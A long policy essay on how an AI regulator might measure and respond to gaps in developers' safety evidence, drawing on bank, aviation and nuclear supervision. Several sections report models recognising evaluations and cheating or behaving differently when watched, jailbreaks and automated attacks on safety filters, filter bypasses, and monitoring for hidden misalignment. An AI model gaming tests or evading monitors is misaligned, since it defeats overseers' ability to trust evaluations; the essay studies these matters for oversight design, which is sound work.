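Woods says one reason bank supervisors care so much about a bank's finances is that a deposit is a debt of the bank, so it is only as safe as the bank itself. The safety of an aircraft or an AI model doesn't depend on its maker's finances in this way, so it would be natural for an AI regulator to act on what a developer builds and releases, as the FAA did with aircraft production.

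Freezing a developer at its current computing power or its newest release would be the easiest such measure to copy. The regulator wouldn't need to estimate how bad the fault is, because it could set the limit at whatever level the firm has already reached. The firm loses more the longer the freeze lasts. Wells Fargo lost little business in the first month of its cap and a great deal over seven years, so the length of the freeze partly adjusted the penalty to the fault, which the level did not. But if a small fault is slow to repair, the regulator can't shorten the freeze to suit it. AI also moves much faster than banking. A developer frozen for even one year might fall so far behind its rivals that lifting the freeze would not restore its position, and a regulator who knew that might hesitate to impose one for anything but a grave fault.

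Freezes also don't reduce existing risks. Wells Fargo kept its $1.95 trillion of assets under the same weak controls, and Boeing could keep building 38 aircraft a month in the same factory. The FAA needed a separate order to ground the aircraft already flying. If a regulator stopped an AI developer from releasing its next model, millions of people could still be using the current one. If the shortfall concerned the current model, the regulator would need to require better safeguards on it or limit its use.

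A regulator would do well to set the conditions for lifting any limit when it imposes the limit. The Federal Reserve's conditions mostly concerned plans and reviews, which left a lot of room for disagreement over whether the bank had done enough. Boeing's indicators were things both sides could count. For an AI developer, comparable indicators might be response times in the simulated thefts that Mehta proposes, or how often outside testers get past the developer's filters.

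To match the size of its response to the size of the shortfall, a regulator would need a measure like the NRC's estimate of the added chance of core damage. The NRC bases that estimate on decades of records of how pumps, valves and operators fail, and on a fairly complete understanding of how a reactor core can be damaged. The estimate also lets the NRC compare faults as different as a dropped generator part and a leaky flood barrier.

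## Can the gap in an AI developer's safety evidence be measured?

A bank supervisor that has doubts about a bank can require it to hold a specific amount of extra capital. A regulator that finds an AI developer's risk report too optimistic also needs a way to measure how far the evidence falls short. Otherwise, it would struggle to justify treating one developer more strictly than another.

There are at least three ways to measure the gap. Mehta scores each AI system on three metrics modelled on bank ratios. Several research groups estimate how much harm a model would cause in an average year. The European Union has developers keep a safety margin of a size they choose. All three rely on tests of AI models, and those tests have become harder to trust.

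### Mehta's three metrics

The first metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), plays the part of risk-weighted assets. It is a rough estimate of how much damage a system could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A stands for autonomy and R for reach, and both run from 0 to 1. A system scores 1 for autonomy if it matches the most autonomous system any developer has run so far. Its reach score compares how many users and other systems it could affect with how many the most widely deployed model could.

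Because the three factors multiply, a very capable model in a sealed environment would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for any model above a certain capability, since a developer can quickly connect a sealed model to other systems. The scales are also relative, so when one developer builds a more autonomous system than any before it, every other system's autonomy score falls, although none of them has become safer.

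The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour has one weight for the tester's independence and another for the tester's access to the model. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain the model on extra examples, and 0.2 for only an ordinary online connection.

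The third, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model behaves safely on a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks, for example whether it keeps refusing what it should refuse.

Mehta applies all three to Model X, an invented research agent that about 400 of its developer's staff use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach because it is internal but writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵ weighted FLOP.

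But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent's tools can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the top of both ranges so that developers gain nothing by withholding information. This gives a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X is in it only because of the uncertainty. Most of the effect comes from reach. Even if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, a reach of 0.25 would put the score at 5.25 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold.

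A system in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X has 588:

| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it is less consistent on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, although it reliably refuses hostile prompts.

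The 412 missing hours resemble the shortfall behind the ECB's bad-loan charge. Everyone can see how large the gap is and that the developer could close it with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, about 840 from the contractor, or 412 from the national institute if the institute had full access.

Mehta says all the thresholds are illustrative and the access weights are placeholders. The choice of weights can decide the result. If the developer's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass.

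Mehta also has no formula that leads from 588 hours to the four controls on Model X: it can send data only to approved destinations, it loses access to the software pipeline until an audit, the developer may not add users or tools, and an independent evaluation must take place before anyone reconsiders its tier. It isn't clear what would be different at 900 hours. A bank, by contrast, can calculate exactly how much less capital it needs if its add-on is 150 basis points instead of 170.

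### Estimating the harm itself

Mehta's metrics are in three different units. Expected harm would give the regulator a single unit, much as the chance of core damage does for nuclear plants.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm AI adds through cyberattacks by multiplying three factors: the number of extra attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. For example, they assume that criminals attempt 50,000 serious ransomware attacks on large companies a year. If AI adds 10% to that number, 60% of the extra attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

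The 60% comes from a test of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. For a model of that ability that anyone could use online, the estimate across ten types of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

A regulator also needs a limit to compare this with. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a yearly total. To stay below that limit, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what open public access would allow.

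Suppose a developer claimed to have reached 1.5%, and the regulator thought the evidence supported only 5%. The shortfall would be about $2.4 billion of expected harm a year. Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to a bank add-on, because the regulator could compare the figure across developers and add it to the figures for other risks.

The $67.9 billion figure depends heavily on assumptions. It scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which Anterola and colleagues put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As that cost rises across the range, the developer's target falls from about 7% of public access to 0.7%. They also chose the number of attempts and the success rates for each type of attack so that the total would match the $500 billion.

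The test result affects only part of the estimated total. About $50 billion comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, and the estimate includes that amount even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. The success rate can also be estimated by multiplying the chances of getting through each step. For the ransom attacks, that gives 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold difference but do not resolve it.

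They make a strong claim only about open public access, where the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion at every value in the range. The estimate ignores how AI helps defenders, but even if better defences cancelled all of the harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. So the method can show that a model is far over a limit, but it can't yet distinguish a shortfall of $2 billion from one of $10 billion.

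Even that much isn't possible for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they are attempted, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm they do. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to escaping detection. AI already helps a great deal with the early, informational stages, but an attacker must get through all six, and several require materials and laboratory skill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats such obstacles as layers of barriers. New design tools and automated laboratories might lower several of them at once. No single test covers all six stages while also being hard enough for current models and validated by outsiders, so Anterola and colleagues decline to set a threshold.

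A workshop of 22 experts found similar problems across the field. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI. They also found no agreement on which method is best. Most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, a group skilled at getting into a network is probably also skilled at moving around inside it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that could be related in this way.

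Developers rarely state a limit on harm that a regulator could hold them to. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and treat those as a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks on whether they state the developer's risk tolerance as a probability times a severity. It gave 0% to one that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because the framework gives no probability for harm on that scale.

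### The safety margin in the European Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, developers define measurable tiers for each severe risk, based mainly on a model's capabilities. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and may go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable.

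The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk. It must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people get around its protections. Developers report the details to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them.

This margin serves a similar purpose to bank capital, since it is there to absorb mistakes in the developer's own assessment. But the Code gives no number or formula for it, and a developer may express its estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which would leave a regulator unable to increase the margin by a set percentage.

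A regulator could apply a safety margin if the tier had a numerical threshold. Anthropic has run trials in which people write laboratory plans with and without a model's help, and it treats a doubling of their scores as a warning level. According to the figures in Anterola and colleagues, its model Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, so both stayed below that level. A 10% margin would have lowered the warning level to 1.8, and both models would have crossed it. The regulator could widen the margin to 15% for a developer whose evidence it doubted and narrow it again later.

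*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this kind of design, recommending margins wide enough to cover the uncertainty in both the risk estimate and the protections. But a 10% change in a test score doesn't correspond to a 10% change in risk, and nobody knows how many attacks the wider margin would prevent. The margin also works only if the score is right. The next model in Anthropic's series, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Perhaps it was, but the difference may have been noise from a small trial, or the model may have recognised the trial and held back.

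### Models that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that AI models can often tell a test from real use. Test results lose their value if models then behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an examination of a Claude model's internal activity, which showed signs that the model recognized a test in about 26% of problems from a standard programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Models from several countries now have this ability. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost none of this ability to nearly the American level within a few months.

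The effect on behaviour can be large. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative.

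Still, it shows how fragile a score like Mehta's could be. If we treat the share of honest runs as a crude robustness score, Fable 5.2 falls below the illustrative floor of 0.75 without the extra line (0.66) and passes with it (0.93). Anthropic found something similar in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). When its researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it voiced less awareness of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some of the traps.

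*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. A regulator therefore can't simply mark down test scores on the assumption that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other research that found models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested.

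So the correction might go up for one model and down for another. Mehta's method of taking the cautious end of a range could handle this if the regulator knew how wide the range should be, but at the moment even the developer may not know. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the report gives little idea whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator refused to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

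This problem directly undermines the robustness score and can distort the capability tests behind a harm estimate or a safety margin. It doesn't affect the count of testing hours, but an hour of testing provides less evidence if the model knows it is being tested.

### Abilities that testers miss

A model may also score low because the testers didn't bring out its full capabilities. Developers and regulators call this under-elicitation, and it is one of the errors the Code's margin has to allow for.

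AI models work through text in small pieces called tokens, so a larger token allowance gives a model more room to try things. In the simulated network attack, for example, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model's score therefore depends on how much effort goes into the test, and a well-funded criminal may put in more effort than the tester did.

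Anterola and colleagues suggest testing every model with the same allowance of 100 million tokens, the same surrounding software and the same number of attempts. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model's success rate was reliably above zero. This is a sensible way to make developers comparable, and it resembles the ECB's use of standard reports for its provisional scores. But a model that fails at 100 million tokens might still succeed at a billion.

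One lucky run can also trigger the suggested rule, which it was meant to prevent. The rule requires the lower end of a statistical range for the model's success rate to be above zero, but the method used to calculate the range puts the lower end above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice in ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

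### How far evaluators disagree

Repeating a test can change the result considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview succeeded at the network attack in three of ten attempts. In a later evaluation, it succeeded in six.

People disagree more when they have to say what a test result means for the outside world. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the research organisation SaferAI studied this by building models of nine types of cyberattack. For one type, ransom attacks on smaller companies, the team asked nine security experts how the risk would change if an AI could solve tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. A computer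 drew repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems. One expert estimated that a figure would be a third of what it would be without AI, but may have misread the question.

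Since the process takes each expert weeks or months, the team also tried using an AI model to simulate the experts. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

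For comparison, the ECB's range for a score of 2 runs from 10 to 25 basis points, so two supervisors who agree on the score can differ by a factor of 2.5 at most. An AI regulator could limit disagreement in the same way by setting fixed ranges, but it would have much less evidence for choosing them. Better data may not arrive soon. Jackson and colleagues note that reports of past attacks often differ widely on the damage, which makes it hard to check a model against them. As criminals adopt AI, it will also get harder to know how much harm they would have done without it.

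Developers may respond differently even to a result that everyone accepts. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable at cyberattacks and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it required no response to the result. A regulator could fix this part of the problem fairly easily by setting one threshold for all developers.

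### Gaming the numbers

Once a number determines how strictly a regulator treats a firm, the firm has a reason to improve the number by whatever means is easiest. Banks did this through their own risk models, and regulators responded with the output floor, which prevents a bank's modelled figure from counting as less than 72.5% of the standard table's figure.

Suppose the table gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own models give €60 billion. At the 8% minimum, the bank would need €4.8 billion of capital under its own models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to €72.5 billion and the capital it needs to €5.8 billion. The floor doesn't affect a bank whose models give €80 billion, so banks can still game their models down to the floor.

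Mehta proposes three counterparts. The first is a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would give the same system the same score. Second, developers would publish their own score next to the standard one, to expose large differences. Third, outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting. Mehta's requirements would rest mainly on results over weeks or months, so that a single good result would count for little. But if a test found a dangerous ability above a level fixed in advance, the controls would tighten at once.

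Mehta gives no percentage for the AI floor. If developers got the same discount as banks, Model X's score could fall from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵, which would take it out of the strictest tier. That may be a reason to allow no discount. Choosing the values in the standard table is a harder problem. A bank regulator can check the weight for mortgages against decades of defaults and raise it if losses turn out higher. AI regulators have no such record to show whether an agent with lasting memory should score 0.7 or 0.5 for autonomy, so a standard table would make scores consistent without making them accurate.

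A developer could inflate its testing hours more simply, by paying people to repeat attacks that others have already tried. Mehta would discount duplicated work, so someone would have to judge which work is duplicated.

The robustness score is probably the easiest of the three to game, and a developer might do it without meaning to. If the test tasks stay the same, training can teach a model to do well on those tasks in particular. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained models not to scheme. Covert misbehaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. A standard table wouldn't catch this, and neither would publishing two scores, because both would come from the same misleading behaviour.

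An auditor can more reliably check quantities recorded outside the model, such as computing used, users connected, tools enabled and hours of independent testing. A regulator could reasonably put those into a formula. It would do better to use robustness scores and harm estimates as reasons to adjust a provisional score, as the ECB does with inspections and board papers.

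## Could stronger safeguards do the job?

A supervisor who doubts a developer's protections can order the developer to improve them. A better filter or lock reduces the danger that worried the supervisor, whereas extra capital leaves a bank's faults in place.

The right order would depend on the fault. The supervisor could demand:

- better misuse filters, if people can talk the model into helping with a weapon
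- tighter security for the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), if thieves could copy them and run the model without filters
- wider monitoring, if the developer might not notice its own AI agents misbehaving
- more testing by outsiders, if most of the evidence comes from the developer's own team
- safeguards one level above what the developer says the model needs, if the supervisor doubts the tests of what the model can do.

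The last of these is closest to a capital add-on. The supervisor wouldn't have to prove that the model is more dangerous than the developer says, only that the developer hasn't shown otherwise. But the order depends on safeguards coming in levels, which is only partly true of the frameworks developers use now.

### How developers match safeguards to abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the framework also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In May 2026, the company called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

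The safeguards also vary by field. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, High capability in biology triggers both security controls and misuse filters, while High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability, the level above High. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that an upcoming model might be Critical for cyberattacks, and said it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training. If a supervisor had ordered safeguards "one level above High" a year earlier, there would have been no written specification to follow.

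The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for each risk and recommends how much security each one needs, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. The framework has no such scale for misuse filters. Instead, the developer makes a safety case before release, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

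### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic once had the system best suited to an order of this kind. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

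Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends security of about RAND's level 4 for any developer whose model could stand in for the few world-class experts able to design a new biological weapon. For its own models of this kind, it promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3, to more kinds of request.

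Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document that fill much of the role the pause commitment did. It issues a risk report every three to six months, and it keeps a roadmap of dated goals for better protections, though these goals are "not hard commitments". In May 2026, for example, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security project from May to September. In October it judged that it had broadly met the goal, although it had put most of its effort into prototypes and had not focused on the matching physical security.

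Anthropic says it changed its policy because of competition. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying highly capable models in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite adds that Anthropic could always revise the old policy, though it had let people think the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with honesty but says it has replaced real barriers to release with arguments that it judges reasonable itself.

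A supervisor could solve much of the competition problem, because it can bind a developer's rivals too. Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether their arguments are adequate. An order against the developer with the weakest evidence would also put the burden on the firm Anthropic is worried about rather than on the careful one.

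Anthropic also replaced its fixed lists of controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid", with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers it should consider. This is probably better engineering, since nobody knows which controls will work best in two years. But it leaves a supervisor with no predefined stricter set of controls to require. The supervisor can ask for a stronger argument, but must then judge whether the developer has made one.

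### Five levels of security

Each level of RAND's 2024 scale describes the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to keep away from its model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
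| 4 | A leading state agency, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

An order to move from level 2 to level 3 therefore means preparing for an attacker with 100 times as much money. The ECB can add 10 basis points to a bank's requirement, but this scale has no comparably small step. RAND also thought in 2024 that developers couldn't reach level 5 without help from national security agencies.

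RAND lists controls for each security level, and an inspector can check whether a developer has them. Counting those controls wouldn't give a supervisor meaningful smaller steps between levels, because a developer with 40 of 50 would still have ten gaps and a thief needs only one. Anthropic's roadmap also describes security as a matter of the weakest link. Security is slow to improve as well. Anthropic's target for achieving most of a long list of security upgrades is July 2027, so an order to strengthen safeguards wouldn't protect anyone in the meantime.

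### Measuring resistance in hours

Misuse filters come closer to having a continuous scale, because testers can record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. This is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

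The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gains in resistance to the effort and money that companies put in, not to more capable models. This is encouraging for a regulator, since it can demand both. But it also means that a developer ordered to improve the time for one subject may improve little else.

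Hours measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how much damage it would allow. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with levels from 0 to 4. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total sets a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scale resembles the nuclear regulator's colours.

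A supervisor could use such a scale to set repair deadlines, perhaps a day for level 4 and a month for level 2. It would work less well for grading the safeguards as a whole, because the rating depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find a famous software flaw discovered in 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then but would rate 0 now, since every scanner detects the flaw. The industry has not yet agreed on any such scale.

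### Tightening a filter, and who pays for it

In June 2026 the US government responded to a doubt about a safeguard, and the developer strengthened it. Before releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK institute and others, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Then Amazon reported a narrower one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

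The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, an AI system that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers only one technique. The practical benefit may also have been small, because 9to5Google reported that Anthropic found every other model it tested, including several older ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw.

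The episode does show how quickly a developer can tighten a filter. Anthropic's classifier blocks a band of probably harmless requests in case some are dangerous. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Among safeguards, widening the margin is the closest equivalent to a capital add-on, because a supervisor could order it at once and let the developer narrow the margin as the evidence improved.

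Stronger safeguards can make a model less useful to legitimate users. The new classifier interrupts ordinary coding work more often, including work by people trying to defend their systems. Anthropic at first diverted almost every biology question from Fable 5 to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a better classifier, introduced in August, cut these diversions by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still among those diverted, so professional biologists couldn't use the model for much of their work.

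The 85% reduction also means that a supervisor can't judge how well a filter protects by how many requests it blocks. Anthropic retrained the classifier to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately, and checked that it still generally caught the dangerous ones. A developer that blocks ten times as many requests as its rival may just have a less accurate filter.

Computing power is the other main cost. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a design that examined questions and answers together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. The researchers then reduced that cost by first running everything through a check that used less computing. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.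 These costs give owners a reason to satisfy the supervisor, as a capital add-on does, but also a reason to look for the cheapest filter that passes.

### An order for 30 more hours

Suppose a developer claims that its filters make serious biological misuse very unlikely. Its evidence is that outside experts needed ten hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The supervisor thinks ten hours is too little for a model this capable and orders the developer to raise that average to 40.

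The order needs a standard test, or the developer could reach 40 hours by hiring worse testers. The supervisor might choose ten independent experts, give them all the same access, and judge success on a secret set of questions. Results would still vary. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, an average of 40 hours among ten testers is consistent with a true average anywhere from 23 to 83 hours, and an average of ten hours with one from 6 to 21. Ten testers are therefore just enough to distinguish 40 hours from ten, and the test would take about 400 expert hours. To distinguish 50 hours from 40 by the same standard, the supervisor would need more than 300 testers.

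Under the same assumption, someone who gives up after five hours would have a 39% chance of success against the old filter and a 12% chance against the new one. The new filter therefore helps, especially if most would-be attackers give up quickly. But a team willing to spend 200 hours would almost certainly succeed against the old filter and would still have a 99% chance against the new one. To estimate how many attacks the new filter would prevent, the supervisor would need to know how many attackers of each kind there are. These figures also apply only to attackers who work alone. Once someone shares a jailbreak, nobody else needs to spend 40 hours finding one, so the supervisor would want a limit on how long the developer takes to notice and block it.

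A filter that withstands an expert for 40 hours may fall much sooner to someone with an automated attack system. By October 2026, Anthropic had built such a system to attack its own biological filters. It tested the system on eight questions and three generations of filters, and the system beat the best entries from people competing for rewards in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months. Anthropic says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

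A filter's resistance can collapse when someone outside the company discovers a new way around it, without any change in the developer's records. Bank capital can also lose value, but usually because the bank has lost money, which shows up in its accounts. The supervisor would therefore have to repeat the test often. With its own automated attack system, it could test every developer's filters each week for far less than 400 expert hours. These tests would measure resistance only to automated attackers, though such attackers are probably becoming more common.

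A filter that holds out for forty hours also doesn't stop people who reach the model by a route without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Anthropic had overlooked those platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without a biological filter.

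Misalignment needs different protections from misuse. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how the developer tests them, while the risk of the developer losing control depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back if something looks wrong. Anthropic separately argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong covert abilities and are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and restrictions provide further protection.

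A supervisor could order more monitoring for this risk, for example by requiring the developer to review 95% of what its internal agents do instead of 60%. It could easily check whether the developer had met that target. Measuring how much misbehaviour the monitors catch is harder, because someone has to plant examples to test them, and a capable model might hide its misbehaviour better than those examples are hidden.

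### How safeguards do on the five tests

A developer can strengthen some safeguards gradually, for example by widening a filter slightly or monitoring a larger share of an agent's work. But security against theft improves in large steps, each protecting against an attacker with ten or a hundred times the budget of the one before.

The strength of safeguards is *measurable* only with repeated testing. An inspector can confirm that a control exists or that a filter is running, but can only estimate how strong it is, and that estimate has a wide margin of error and soon goes out of date. A supervisor could therefore enforce an increase from 10 to 40 in the hours a safeguard must withstand attack, but not an increase from 40 to 42.

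The most serious objection to requiring stronger safeguards is that each one addresses only a particular risk. Bank capital can absorb any kind of loss, but making a model's biology safeguards take 30 hours longer to jailbreak can't make up for weak protection against theft, or even for safeguards in another field that can be jailbroken in ten minutes. The supervisor would have to write a separate order for each fault.

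Stronger safeguards offer the most protection of any measure a supervisor could order, provided it orders the right ones. A wider filter, for example, starts blocking dangerous requests as soon as the developer switches it on, even if the developer never improves its risk assessment.

Stronger safeguards are also fairly *reversible*. Anthropic's biology update shows that a developer can narrow a broad filter once it has a better one. Customers who left in the meantime may not come back, and the developer can't recover what it spent on security, but neither loss stops it from building or releasing models later.

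If the developer tried and failed, a supervisor would still need something else to impose. Current filters might not be able to achieve forty hours, and a fine wouldn't change that. The developer could then restrict the model to users it trusts, or not release it until the filter is good enough. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic chose to wait in November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its protections could keep up.

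## Could delaying or narrowing a model's release do the job?

If a developer can't yet make its safeguards good enough, a supervisor could order it to delay or restrict the model's release. The order might set how long the developer must wait, or who may use the model in the meantime. An inspector can check compliance by counting days or users, though users are slightly harder to count. Developers delayed several of their own models in 2026, so a supervisor would have some experience to draw on.

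### What developers held back in 2026

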